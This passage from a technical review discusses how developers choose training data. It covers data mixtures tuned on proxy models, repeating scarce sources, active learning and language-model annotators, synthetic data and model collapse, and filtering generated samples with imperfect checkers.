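4. Use the regression to score a very large number of candidate mixtures, and train the large model on the best.

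The blog summary *[ICLR 2025] RegMix* describes 512 proxies with 1 million parameters each, trained on 1 billion tokens. The regression's predictions had a rank correlation with the measured losses of 0.98 using decision trees and 0.90 using a linear model. These figures show that the regression predicts losses well for other models of the same tiny size, but not whether a large model would rank the mixtures the same way. The chosen mixture will also favour data that resembles the target text in step 3.

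*RegMix-D* (2026) extends the method to a mixture that changes during training. To compare methods fairly, it retrains the target model on the published DoReMi and RegMix mixtures with identical settings, though with only one seed per mixture.

Proxies for this kind of survey can take little compute to train. *LinMix* (2026) estimates that 512 proxies of 30 million parameters would take about 100 GPU hours, 4 per cent of the 2,500 needed to train a 4-billion-parameter model on 120 billion tokens. Some developers use far more compute. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes training about 60 proxies for each study of its data, each with roughly 0.5 billion parameters and on about 60 billion tokens, for a total of about 3.6 trillion tokens per study. One reason to use larger proxies is that tiny models can't do some of the tasks that matter. *Decouple Searching from Training*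 (2026) argues that mixtures tuned on tiny models often fail to carry over to mathematics and code, and proposes searching for a mixture by merging trained models instead.

### The Marin mixture

The Marin project, which trains language models in the open, applied the regression method to the 25.25 trillion tokens from 152 datasets that Held describes. An unsupervised model sorts the documents into 40 topics, and a quality scorer sorts them into five bands, with separate thresholds for code, prose and mathematics, which gives 200 buckets. The project did just over 1,000 small training runs, each with different shares for the buckets, and fitted a regression that predicts benchmark scores from those shares. It has published the runs and the code.

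A thousand runs are enough to estimate a separate effect for each of 200 buckets, but not how each of the 19,900 pairs of buckets interacts, so the regression has to simplify. If two buckets teach much the same thing and either is enough, a purely additive formula will overrate having both.

The mixture most likely went into Marin's largest model, which has 535 billion parameters and uses 23 billion of them for each token, though Held refers only to the project's "most recent large-scale run". *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B* (Dial, 2026) reports that the model finished pretraining on 5 November 2026, after 18 trillion tokens. The data mixture changed twice during pretraining, once in an update and once at the start of a planned second phase.

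It is still unknown whether the regression chose a good mixture at that scale. Hall (2026), in *Marin 535B-A23B launch note*, wrote in September that the run was closely following its predictions, but a forecast of the training loss can be accurate even for a mediocre mixture. Testing the choice would require training the same model on a different mixture, or at least comparing the finished model's benchmark scores with those the regression predicted, and no such comparison appears to be public.

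### Whether the best mixture depends on model size

Two studies from 2026 suggest that the best mix of sources changes with the length of training when a valuable source is small enough to need repeating. *Repetition Mismatch* mixed 117 million tokens of good Wikipedia articles with web text and trained models of five sizes, from 30 million to 1.17 billion parameters. For each model size and training length, the researchers looked for the share of Wikipedia text that gave the lowest loss on held-out Wikipedia articles. That share fell as training got longer and the articles were repeated more.

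In short runs, the best number of repetitions was about the same for models of all sizes, but in longer runs it differed by model size. A run one-sixteenth as long as the full one overestimated the best share by 25 percentage points for the smallest model and by 85 points for the largest, so the best share in the full run must have been much lower for the largest model.

To fix this, the researchers shrink the good source in proportion to the run. A short run with a sixteenth of the tokens gets a sixteenth of the Wikipedia articles, so it repeats each article as often as the full run does. The table gives the error, in percentage points, in the share predicted for the largest model. Where there are several run lengths, the prediction extends a straight line through their results.

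| Training lengths tried | Tokens, as a share of the full run | Error with the whole source | Error with the source shrunk to match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% | 85 | 10 |
| 2 | 19% | 9 | 10 |
| 3 | 44% | 5 | 22 |
| 4 | 94% | 1 | 11 |

Matching the repetition makes a single short run informative, although for the 30-million-parameter model it raised the error from 25 points to 55. With runs of two or more lengths, the ordinary method does as well or better, because the fitted line captures the downward trend. The token figures count only one run at each length, but finding the best share takes many runs, with shares tried in steps of 5 points. The proxy and target models were always the same size, so the experiment doesn't test the usual practice of choosing a mixture with a smaller model.

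*Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (Sedova, Seto and colleagues, 2026) reports over 2,000 training runs on models of 101 to 805 million parameters. The main experiments mixed a limited amount of German with unlimited English. If the German text has D distinct tokens and takes a share h of a run of T tokens, the model trains on it r = hT/D times. The loss on German began to rise at about the same r regardless of h and D.

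The best number of repetitions reached 15 to 20, well above the four or so at which repetition starts to lose value when the whole dataset repeats. Sedova and colleagues attribute this to the English text, which stays fresh and keeps the model from simply memorising the German. They estimate the value of the repeated source as

D × [1 + r₁(1 − e^(−(r − 1)/r₁))]

where r₁ is a constant fitted to the runs. If r₁ were 10, four passes would be worth about 3.6 passes over new text, 20 passes would be worth 9.5, and no amount of repetition would be worth more than 11.

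With 50 million German tokens, the best German share was 9.5 per cent for the 101-million-parameter model and 1.9 per cent for the 539-million-parameter one. Both models trained for about 100 tokens per parameter, so the larger one trained about five times as long, and at these shares each model repeated the German text about 20 times. The researchers report that larger models overfit sooner and do best with fewer repetitions at a given length of training, but in this pair the longer run seems to have offset that effect. Using the small model's 9.5 per cent share in the larger run would have repeated the German text about 100 times.

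They also used the quality classifier from DCLM to test whether it is better to repeat the best text or include slightly worse text. The top 5 per cent of documents worked best up to about 5 billion training tokens, and the top 10 per cent after that. At 30 billion tokens, the loss was 2.33 with the top 10 per cent and 2.80 with only the top 1 per cent, even though the researchers measured it on the classifier's own training examples of good text.

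## Choosing which examples to label

Trimming, relabelling and reweighting start from examples that already have labels. Often a developer has plenty of unlabelled examples and can afford to label only a few. Settles (2009), in *Active Learning Literature Survey*, cites an estimate that annotating one minute of speech sound by sound takes nearly seven hours. Active learning uses a model to choose which examples people should label, usually in a loop:

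1. Label a small starting set and train a model on it.
2. Use the model to score every example in the unlabelled pool.
3. Buy labels for the highest-scoring examples and add them to the training set.
4. Retrain, and repeat from step 2 until the budget runs out.

In one of Settles's examples, a classifier learned to tell baseball messages from hockey messages in a pool of 2,000. After 30 labels, it was 81 per cent accurate when it chose which messages to label, compared with 73 per cent when they were chosen at random.

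Choosing what to label is harder than choosing what to trim, because the loss, EL2N and influence scores all depend on the label. An active learner can at best average over the labels an example might have. One rule picks the example with the greatest expected gradient length:

Σ_y P(y | x) ‖∇ℓ(x, y; θ)‖

For a logistic regression with two classes, the gradient is (p − 1)x if the label is 1 and px if it is 0, so its expected length is 2p(1 − p)‖x‖. Choosing examples by this length favours those with p near 0.5, but also those with large inputs, whether or not their labels would be useful. Mistakes are also harder to undo than when trimming a dataset, because a removed example can be put back but the money spent on a useless label can't be recovered.

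### Uncertainty and disagreement

Uncertainty sampling picks the examples whose class the model is least sure of. Two common measures are entropy, −Σ p_i ln p_i, which is highest when all classes are equally likely, and the margin, p₁ − p₂, which is the gap between the two most likely classes. Suppose a model gives these probabilities for three photographs:

| Photograph | Cat | Dog | Horse | Entropy | Margin |
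|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.01 | 0.74 | 0.01 |
| B | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 1.07 | 0.15 |
| C | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.39 | 0.85 |

Entropy picks B and the margin picks A. The margin suits a developer who cares only about accuracy, because the model's top choice could change most easily on A. Entropy suits a developer who wants good probabilities for every class. With only two classes, both rules pick the example whose predicted probability is nearest 0.5.

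Neither measure shows why the model is unsure. It may need more examples of that kind, or the photograph may be too blurred for anyone to classify. Query by committee tries to separate these cases by training several models, for instance on different random samples of the labelled data, and picking the examples on which they disagree. One measure of disagreement is

entropy of the average prediction − average entropy of the individual predictions

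Disagreement between models can be measured as the entropy, or uncertainty, of their average prediction minus the average entropy of their individual predictions. If two models both give a photograph a 0.5 chance of being a cat, the measure is 0.693 − 0.693 = 0. If one gives 0.9 and the other 0.1, the average prediction is still 0.5, but the measure is 0.693 − 0.325 = 0.368. This is the information the label is expected to give about which model is right. BALD (Bayesian active learning by disagreement) applies this idea to a single network by running it several times with different random parts switched off.

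A more direct rule estimates how much labeling each candidate would reduce the model's future error. It retrains the model once for each label a candidate might have, then averages the results. With 10,000 candidates and ten classes, choosing one example takes 100,000 training runs, so researchers have mostly used the rule with small models or approximations.

### Covering the pool

Sener and Savarese (2017), in *Active Learning for Convolutional Neural Networks*, ignore uncertainty and choose examples that cover the pool. They look for the set s of labelled examples that minimises

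max_i min_(j in s) Δ(x_i, x_j)

where Δ is the distance between two images in the network's final layer. This is the largest distance from any image to its nearest labelled one, called the covering radius. CRAIG, the coreset method for trimming, keeps the sum of such distances small instead of the largest one.

Finding the best set is intractable for large pools, but a greedy algorithm can find one whose radius is at most twice the smallest possible. It repeatedly adds the image farthest from any labelled image. If the pool were the numbers 1, 2, 3, 2 and 12, and one of the 2s already had a label, the algorithm would pick the 12 next and cut the radius from 10 to 1. Labelling the 12 makes sense if it is a rare but real case, but is a waste if it is a measurement error. Sener and Savarese's full method therefore allows one in 10,000 images to fall outside the radius.

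They justify the rule with a bound. If the model fits its labelled examples perfectly, then with probability at least 1 − γ its average loss over all n examples is at most

δ(λ₁ + λ₂LC) + √(L² ln(1/γ) / 2n)

Here δ is the covering radius, λ₁ and λ₂ limit how fast the loss and the class probabilities change with the input, L is the largest possible loss, and C is the number of classes. The number of labels does not appear in the bound, so an extra label improves it only by shrinking the radius. In experiments on three image datasets, the method beat random choice and every uncertainty rule tested. It helped less on CIFAR-100 than on CIFAR-10, which is consistent with the factor C in the bound.

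### How the rules fail

A model trained on very few labels gives poor probabilities, so its uncertainty is an unreliable guide to which examples to label. It may assign high probability to the wrong label for a kind of example it has never seen, and uncertainty sampling will then not select examples of that kind. Researchers call this the cold-start problem. A larger random starting set helps but uses much of the labeling budget.

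Choosing examples in batches causes a second problem. Retraining a deep network after every label is impractical, so developers buy hundreds or thousands of labels at a time. If the pool has fifty near-copies of a confusing photograph, all fifty get about the same score and may end up in one batch. Sener and Savarese tested an idealised uncertainty rule that used each image's true loss, which a real method could not compute before the image was labelled. Random choice beat this rule, and a plot of 1,000 images the rule had chosen showed large parts of the pool with no labels.

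Some examples are uncertain because they are unusual, and their labels say little about the rest of the pool. As a remedy, Settles describes multiplying an example's uncertainty by its average similarity to the pool. This works for isolated oddities, but hard examples can also come in large groups. *Mind Your Outliers!* (Karamcheti, Krishna and colleagues, 2021) studied models that answer questions about photographs. Entropy, BALD, core-set selection and several related rules failed to beat random choice on four datasets, even when the starting set was half the pool. The rules kept choosing questions that the models could not learn to answer, such as "What does the symbol on the blanket mean?", which requires outside knowledge. When the researchers removed such questions from the pool, active learning became more efficient.

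Also, on the largest of the human-written datasets, going from 200,000 labels to all 400,000 raised accuracy by only 2 per cent, so no rule for choosing among the second 200,000 could have helped much.

The chosen data may also suit only the model that chose them. Lowell, Lipton and Wallace tested this in *Practical Obstacles to Deploying Active Learning* (2018), using four text-classification datasets and three kinds of model. Active learning beat random choice in 60.9 per cent of comparisons when the same kind of model chose the data and trained on them, but in only 37.5 per cent when one kind chose and another trained. For example, a recurrent network trained on a fifth of a set of movie reviews was 67.2 per cent accurate when the reviews were chosen at random, 67.0 per cent when it chose them itself, and 65.1 per cent when a support vector machine, a simpler classifier, chose them.

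This matters because people often keep a labelled dataset longer than the model they first trained on it. Lowell and colleagues found that transfer gave consistent gains on finding names in text, even when the models differed. But newer models can still have problems with transfer. *Towards Computationally Feasible Deep Active Learning* (2022) found that BERT and ELECTRA, two pretrained language models of similar size, were not interchangeable for choosing each other's data. The same difficulty arises when selecting from existing biological data. In *CALIMEM*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) ranked 12 standard selection recipes on one dataset, and the recipe that came first for one model came eleventh for another.

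### How many labels active learning saves

The best recent results show large savings in labels. In *ATGen* (2025), a study of text generation, random selection needed labels for over 12 per cent of TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, to match active learning with 4 per cent. *ALLabel* (2025) chose which scientific texts to label as examples for a language model's prompt. Labelling 5 to 9 per cent of the texts gave performance within 2 per cent of that from labelling them all. Compared with the best competing selection method, it saved only 9.1 per cent of the labels.

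The advantage of active learning over random choice often shrinks as the labelling budget grows, because a large random sample already covers most of the pool. *Loss-Based Active Learning for Neural Abstractive Summarization* (2026) found active learning most useful with a budget of 150 labels. In one setting with a larger budget, random choice was the first method to reach 90 per cent of full-data performance, after 1,600 labels.

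The kind of random choice used for comparison matters too. *Robust Active Learning for Few-Shot Example Selection in Text-to-SQL* (2026) chose example questions to help a language model write database queries, and its method beat plain random choice. But with larger budgets, stratified random choice, which draws a set share from each group of examples, did at least as well as the method in all but one of the evaluations. Much of the method's advantage may therefore have come from spreading its choices across groups, which can be done without active learning.

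Developers can also choose which test questions to label, though this changes how the model is measured rather than its training data. *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026) estimated a model's performance with the same precision using an average of 22.9 per cent fewer labels.

Such figures come from experiments in which the researchers already had all the labels and could try several rules. A developer with a new dataset has to pick one rule in advance. Lowell and colleagues found that in 75 per cent of their settings, at least one rule beat random choice, but the best rule varied, and finding it would have required a large random sample of labels.

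### Language models as annotators

Labels are still scarce. *Reassessing Active Learning Adoption in Contemporary NLP* (2025) surveyed people who work with language data, and 94 per cent of them called annotation a limiting factor, according to *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues, 2026). But a language model can now label a whole pool of examples for less than people charge to label a small part of it. The survey *From Selection to Generation* (2025) describes systems in which language models choose the examples, label them, or write new ones.

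Hakimi and colleagues compared human and machine labels for detecting hostility to immigrants in German TikTok comments. In their active learning runs, they started with 30 labels and added 50 more in each of ten rounds. The table gives results for one of the four pretrained networks they trained as classifiers, averaged over ten seeds. Macro-F1 averages the F1 scores for hostile and other comments.

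| Annotator | Comments chosen by | Labels | Cost of labels | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | Random choice | 530 | $44 | 0.677 |
| People | Entropy | 530 | $44 | 0.703 |
| People | No selection | 3,800 | $316 | 0.726 |
| GPT-5.2 | Random choice | 530 | $0.57 | 0.699 |
| GPT-5.2 | Entropy | 530 | $0.57 | 0.714 |
| GPT-5.2 | No selection | 3,800 | $4.10 | 0.760 |
| GPT-5.2 | No selection | 24,774 | $28 | 0.771 |

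They conclude that active learning had no reliable advantage over random choice. That is fair for the four rules they tested as a group, but it slightly understates the results for entropy, which beat random choice on all four networks when people supplied the labels, by 0.002 to 0.026. With GPT-5.2's labels, entropy did better than random choice on two networks, the same on one and worse on one. Even the largest of these gains is much smaller than the gain from having GPT-5.2 label everything, which also cost less than 530 human labels.

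The pool was unusually favourable to random choice because another language model had already filtered 277,902 comments to the 25,974 that discussed immigration, for about $6. In an unfiltered pool, most randomly chosen comments would have been irrelevant, and an active rule might have avoided them.

The quality of the machine labels depended on the prompt. GPT-5.2 flagged 30.2 per cent of the pool when asked in a single question whether a comment was hostile to immigrants. When the researchers split this into two questions, whether the comment referred to immigrants or immigration and whether it portrayed them negatively, the figure fell to 21.8 per cent, close to the 21.7 per cent in the human-labelled evaluation set. GPT-5.2 still found hostility in comments about border control far more often than people did, and buying more of its labels would not correct this systematic error. On one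 of the four networks, the full human-labelled set also gave a better classifier than 24,774 machine labels. People still had to label the 1,200 comments used to evaluate all the classifiers.

Other results with machine labels are also mixed. *Next Generation Active Learning* (2026) combined labels from several small language models and reported performance comparable to active learning with human annotators. In *ATGen*, switching to machine labels lowered quality by several points on school mathematics problems, though active selection still beat random choice.

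Pretraining reduces the number of labels a model needs to learn a task. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) tested active selection of preference data for DPO, a method that trains a model on pairs of chosen and rejected answers. It found little or no benefit over random selection and attributed this partly to what the models had learned in pretraining. The experiments covered one selection method, two datasets and models of up to 7 billion parameters.

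### MinerU2.5-Pro

Disagreement between models can also determine which examples need a human annotator. In *MinerU2.5-Pro*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) used it to build training data for document parsing, which converts PDF pages into structured text. They had noticed that parsers with very different architectures failed on the same pages, and suspected the training data, so they kept the 1.2-billion-parameter architecture of their earlier model, MinerU2.5, and rebuilt its data.

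They ran MinerU2.5 and two other models on a large collection of pages and compared the outputs:

- Easy: MinerU2.5 agrees with at least one of the others. The shared output becomes the label.
- Medium: the other two agree with each other but not with MinerU2.5. Their output becomes the label, and the example shows the model something it gets wrong.
- Hard: all three disagree, so there is no label to trust.

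For hard formulas and tables, the team's software renders the proposed label as an image, because models are poor at judging from code how a formula or table will look. A larger model then compares this image with the original and tries to fix errors in the label. Human experts correct the remaining errors, starting with those the model found but couldn't fix. This produced 192,000 expert-annotated examples, alongside about 65.5 million with automatic labels. The earlier model had trained on fewer than 10 million pages.

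The method is weakest on the easy group, where a mistake that both models make becomes a training label without any person seeing it. Wang and colleagues observed that different parsers share failures, so this will probably happen sometimes.

The table shows scores out of 100 on OmniDocBench v1.6, a benchmark the team revised for this work. The hard pages come from the group on which the three models disagreed, and the team kept them out of training.

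| Model | Standard pages | Hard pages | All pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| MinerU2.5 | 93.23 | 91.65 | 92.98 |
| After training on 65.5 million automatic labels | 94.54 | 93.10 | 94.29 |
| After adding the expert-annotated examples | 95.60 | 93.84 | 95.25 |
| After reinforcement learning | 96.12 | 94.08 | 95.69 |

The total gain is 2.71 points, enough to put the model ahead of much larger ones. The gain comes from both the data and the training strategy, as Wang and colleagues say in some places, though in others they credit the data alone. They held the architecture fixed but changed the learner's loss in the last stage, which used reinforcement learning to reward the model directly for high scores on the benchmark's own measures. Without that stage, the gain is 2.27 points.

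Some of the 2.27 points may come from longer training. In the corresponding first stage, MinerU2.5 made two passes over 6.9 million examples, while the new model made one pass over 65.5 million, so it received nearly five times as much training. The learning rates and batch sizes also varied between stages.

The results are even weaker evidence for choosing pages by disagreement. Adding the expert-annotated hard examples raised the score by 1.06 points on standard pages but only 0.74 on hard pages, which were the target. Wang and colleagues do not report a model trained on the same number of randomly chosen pages with equally careful labels, so better labels and a larger dataset alone could explain the improvement.

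## Adding synthetic data

A developer who can't collect or label more examples can write them or generate them with a program. These synthetic data teach a model something new only if they contain information that the existing data lack. The four usual methods of producing synthetic data get this information from different sources.

| Operation | Example | Source of the new information | Typical failure |
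|---|---|---|---|
| Altering an example so that its label still holds | Mirroring a photograph of a cat | A person's knowledge that the change doesn't affect the label | Mirroring a "b" makes a "d" |
| Interpolating between rare examples | An invented fraud case halfway between two real ones | An assumption that whatever lies between two members of a class also belongs to it | The invented case falls among honest payments |
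| Rewriting existing text | Turning a web page into questions and answers | The page supplies the facts, and the rewriting model supplies the form and sometimes extra knowledge | The model adds errors or gives every page the same form |
| Generating new examples | Asking a model for a textbook chapter | The generator's own training data, or an outside check on its output | The new model inherits the generator's mistakes and gaps |

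### Altering and interpolating examples

The augmentation that worked well in Ng's competition altered existing examples. Training a model on ten rotated copies of a cat photograph teaches it that rotation doesn't matter, but not what other cats look like. Whether an altered example keeps its correct label depends on the task. A handwritten digit keeps its label when its colour changes, but a photograph labelled "ripe tomato" may not.

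SMOTE (synthetic minority over-sampling technique), which Chawla and colleagues introduced in 2002, adds examples of a rare class:

1. Pick a rare example x and find its nearest neighbours within the same class, usually five.
2. Choose one neighbour, x′, at random, and a random number u between 0 and 1.
3. Add the point x + u(x′ − x), with the rare class as its label.

If two fraudulent payments were £200 at 2:00 and £400 at 4:00, and u is 0.25, the new example is a fraudulent payment of £250 at 2:30. Repeating the two real cases would give the class the same extra weight, but a model could memorise them more easily.

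SMOTE interpolates between existing examples, so it adds no new observations and can't produce a case more extreme than those already collected. If it paired examples at random, the new points would have only two thirds of the variance of the real ones. Using near neighbours reduces this shrinkage. The method suits tables of measurements better than photographs, because averaging two photographs produces a double exposure. It can also spread labelling errors, because interpolating from one mislabelled example may produce several more.

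### Why a Gaussian collapses

When models train on the output of earlier models, they can lose quality or variety over the generations, a problem researchers call model collapse. The simplest case is a Gaussian, or bell curve, which has two parameters, a mean and a variance. Suppose each generation draws n samples from the previous generation's curve, fits a new curve to them and throws the samples away. The maximum-likelihood estimate of the variance is the samples' average squared distance from their mean.

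Around the true mean, the samples have an average squared distance of σ². But the sample mean misses the true mean by an average squared distance of σ²/n, and it always moves toward the samples. The expected estimate is therefore

σ² − σ²/n = σ² (n − 1)/n

With 100 samples, the expected variance falls by 1 per cent per generation. It has halved after 69 generations and is 37 per cent of its initial value after 100.

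Dividing by n − 1 instead of n corrects this bias but doesn't prevent collapse. Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, show that the expected variance then stays constant, but the variance in each run still goes to zero. The random errors multiply, so a variance that rises by half and then falls by half ends at 75 per cent of its starting value. A few runs with very large variances keep the average constant. With 100 samples, the median variance after 100 generations is about 36 per cent of the original with the correction and 13 per cent without it.

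The number of generations before collapse grows roughly in proportion to the sample size n. Suresh and colleagues find that words similarly tend to last longer the more often they occur. A word that occurs once in a large text has a 37 per cent chance of vanishing in the first resampling, and once gone it can't return. A word that occurs 100 times has at least a 63 per cent chance of surviving 100 generations.

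### Replacing the data or keeping them

Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues ran the best-known experiment, described in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (*Nature*, 2024). They fine-tuned OPT-125m, a small language model, on Wikipedia articles. They then had the model continue each 64-token block with 64 more tokens, and trained the next generation on this output. Perplexity, roughly the number of tokens a model is choosing between at each step, rose from 20 to 28 on real articles. (Elsewhere the paper gives 34 for the model trained on real text.) By the ninth generation, the model continued a passage about church architecture with a list of jackrabbits of different colours. When each generation also trained on a random tenth of the real data, the damage was minor.

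Some of this narrowing comes from generating the text with beam search, which favors highly probable text and so leaves out rare phrases even before any retraining. Shumailov and colleagues also prove that a Gaussian collapses when it is repeatedly refitted to its own samples. They use the corrected variance, so their result doesn't depend on the steady loss of 1/n of the variance.

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, replied that developers don't throw away their old data. They trained language models of 9 to 125 million parameters on TinyStories, a set of simple children's stories, and had each generation of models write a new dataset of the same size. Test loss rose with every generation when the new stories replaced the old ones, but stayed level or fell when the new stories were added to the old. Dataset size alone doesn't explain the difference,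 because models trained on a fully synthetic dataset that grew at the same rate still got worse, though more slowly.

The Gaussian example shows why keeping earlier data helps. If every batch has n samples, the tenth batch makes up a tenth of the pool, so its random error moves the mean a tenth as much as it would alone and contributes a hundredth as much squared error. The total squared error is the first generation's multiplied by 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …, which stays below 1.65. Gerstgrasser and colleagues prove a similar bound for linear regression, where replacing the data makes the error grow in proportion to the number of generations.

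Error can be bounded and still be too large. Their image models slowly got worse even when all the data was kept, and stopped drawing details such as glasses. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) notes that the final model can be worse than one trained on the real data alone. TinyStories is also an odd choice of "real" data, since GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 generated it.

Later theory clarifies when keeping the data prevents collapse. *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) proves that it does under standard statistical assumptions, and constructs cases outside them in which collapse is arbitrarily fast. *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes* (Turgeman and Tirer, 2026) studies a Gaussian whose training pool also receives fresh real data, with no labels to show which samples are real. With any fixed share of real data in each new batch, however small, the estimates eventually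 converge to the true values, though convergence can be very slow. If less than half of each batch is synthetic, the error in the mean falls as fast as it would with only real data. If nine tenths is synthetic, halving the squared error takes about 32 times as much data instead of twice as much.

Part of the dispute is over what "model collapse" means. In *Position*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) found eight definitions in 28 papers, ranging from any rise in loss to a loss that grows without limit. A model whose loss rises by 40 per cent and then levels off has collapsed under the first definition but not the second. Schaeffer, who also worked on the reply to the *Nature* paper, and his colleagues argue that the catastrophic forms of collapse depend on deleting all earlier data, but they still regard the loss of rare cases as a real threat.

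### How much synthetic text to use

Pretraining studies train a model once on a mixture of web text and text from an existing model. In *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) trained over 1,000 models with up to 3 billion parameters. A 7-billion-parameter model produced the synthetic text by either rephrasing pages from Common Crawl or writing textbook chapters from scratch. When a third of the training text was rephrased, models reached a given loss 5 to 10 times faster than with web text alone at the larger data budgets. Training on rephrased text alone was no faster than training on web text, and training on textbook chapters alone gave notably higher loss.

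Kang and colleagues say the textbook result fits the predictions of model collapse. A simpler possible explanation is that they measured loss on many kinds of real text, and a model trained only on textbooks has had little training on most of them.

*BeyondWeb* (2025) reports larger gains over web text on 14 benchmarks, but it comes from DatologyAI, which sells data curation. The company trained models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters on 60 per cent ordinary web text and 40 per cent synthetic text. The 8-billion-parameter model scored 63.7 per cent, compared with 56.6 for web text alone and 61.1 with Nvidia's synthetic data in place of DatologyAI's. DatologyAI rephrased pages from a high-quality part of DCLM, while the ordinary web text was lightly filtered RedPajama, so the 7.1-point gain over web text alone partly reflects better source pages. The 2.6-point lead over Nvidia's data is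 a fairer measure of the rewriting, because Nvidia's data also came from selected pages.

A smaller experiment in *BeyondWeb* separates some of the causes. A model trained twice on the same 10 billion tokens of good web text scored 45.5 per cent. Replacing the second pass with plain summaries written by an 8-billion-parameter model raised the score to about 46.7, close to the 47.1 from a set of model-written textbooks and stories. DatologyAI's full method reached 50.4.

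The format of the rewritten text can matter more than the size of the model that writes it. In *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) mostly trained 1.2-billion-parameter models on 21 billion tokens of text, half of it good web pages and half rewritten pages. The average benchmark score was 15.3 with pages rewritten as mathematics problems, 13.1 with pages rewritten in the style of Wikipedia, and 13.8 with DCLM's web text. For the mathematics format, a 27-billion-parameter rewriter did slightly worse than a 1-billion-parameter one.

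Variety mattered too. When asked for mathematics problems, Qwen 3 followed the format every time, while SmolLM2 gave a complete solution only 68 per cent of the time. Models trained on SmolLM2's text still performed better. In a larger sample, 7,619 of Qwen 3's 10,000 outputs began with "Problem:". Niklaus and colleagues suggest that a model has less to learn from such uniform text, although SmolLM2 had also been tuned on rewriting tasks, which may have helped.

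*Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints* (Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) counts the compute spent on rewriting, which the other studies leave out. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) also varies the share of synthetic data, in training runs of about a trillion tokens.

| Study | Parameters | Best synthetic share | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kang and colleagues | 200 million to 1 billion | About 30% for rephrased text | 5 to 10 times faster with a third rephrased |
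| *BeyondWeb* | 1, 3 and 8 billion | Not tested (40% throughout) | 6.7 to 7.3 points above web text |
| Niklaus and colleagues | 1.2 billion | 60 to 80% | Benchmark score of 16.8, against 13.8 for web text |
| *Continually self-improving AI* | 3 billion | About 12.5% | Better than real text alone |
| *Continually self-improving AI* | 6 billion | About 25%, the largest share tried | Better than real text alone |
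| Roberts and colleagues | 22 billion | 32% | 0.983 bits per byte, against 1.061 for web text |

The choice of measure probably explains much of the spread in the best synthetic share. The two studies that measured how well models predict varied real text, one by Kang and colleagues and the other by Roberts and colleagues, both found a best share of about 30 per cent. Niklaus and colleagues used benchmarks, many of them in question-and-answer form, and found a much higher best share. Their table format raised the score on the SQuAD reading test by 18.7 points but lowered the score on HellaSwag, a common-sense test. Developers already go beyond 30 per cent. According to DatologyAI's *Eating the Rainbow*, the company supplied Arcee AI with a corpus of more than 10 trillion synthetic tokens and 10 trillion from the web.

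Roberts and colleagues found that the best share grows with the compute budget, from under 10 per cent at 3 × 10¹⁸ operations to 32 per cent at 10²². One reason is that rewriting takes less compute relative to training when the model being trained is larger. Their 1.7-billion-parameter rewriter needs about 6.8 billion operations per rewritten token. Training on that token takes only 0.6 billion operations for a 100-million-parameter model, but 132 billion for a 22-billion-parameter model.

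### Whether a model can outgrow its rewriter

The 22-billion-parameter model predicted text better than its rewriter on 10 of 16 sources, with about a tenth of the rewriter's training compute. The rewriter was still slightly better on average, at 0.972 bits per byte. A third of the model's average gain over training on web text alone came from one source, computer code. The web text contained little code and the rewriter had trained on a lot of it, so that part of the gain probably came from what the rewriter had learned in its own training.

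A second experiment nearly ruled out that possibility. Roberts and colleagues trained a rewriter on 5 billion tokens of web text, giving it the same number of parameters as the model it would write for. The rewriter's only outside help was 1,000 documents that a stronger model had rewritten as examples. Training on a mix of its output and the original text still gave better results than the best run on the original text alone, at every model size up to 3 billion parameters. For the largest model, the best share of synthetic data rose from 13 to 71 per cent as the compute budget grew eightfold.

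The rewriter had almost no information beyond the original text, so the benefit most likely came from the change of wording. If so, rewriting works like rotating photographs when training an image model. It teaches the model that a fact stays the same when the wording changes, and makes the original sentence harder to memorise. *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026) also compared synthetic text with repetition, using models of 400 million to 2 billion parameters. Synthetic text based on a small real corpus was worth up to 5.2 times as many tokens as repeating the corpus.

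It is less clear whether paraphrases help larger models. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) used models of up to 600 million parameters and, according to Roberts and colleagues, projected that paraphrases would stop helping above 7 billion. Roberts and colleagues cite their own 22-billion-parameter run as evidence against this projection. But that run had plenty of fresh web text, whereas the projection came from experiments that extended a fixed corpus, so the run doesn't settle whether the projection holds when data is scarce.

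### Keeping only what passes a check

Developers can also add information by checking what a model generates. For example, they can ask it for many solutions to a programming problem, run each one and train only on those that pass the tests. The tests supply information that the model lacked. *Beyond Model Collapse* (2024) argues that such selection can prevent collapse, and Dohmatob and colleagues' theory of trimming also supports this conclusion.

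The checker doesn't have to be good. Suppose a share p of the samples is right, and the checker passes a share a of the right ones and b of the wrong ones. The share of right samples among those it keeps is

pa / [pa + (1 − p)b]

Suppose 30 per cent of generated samples are right (p = 0.3), and a checker accepts 60 per cent of the right ones (a = 0.6) and 20 per cent of the wrong ones (b = 0.2). Out of 100 samples, it keeps 18 right ones and 14 wrong ones, so 56 per cent of the new training set is right instead of 30 per cent. The checker is correct on 74 per cent of samples, hardly better than the 70 per cent it would get by rejecting everything. It still improves the training set because it accepts right samples more often than wrong ones. The developer has to generate about three samples for each one kept.

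Requiring two such checks would raise the share to 79 per cent if their mistakes were independent, but often they aren't. A model that checks its own work may accept an error for the same reason it made the error. In that case b is close to a, and the check adds almost nothing. Running the code or comparing the answer with a known result avoids this problem.

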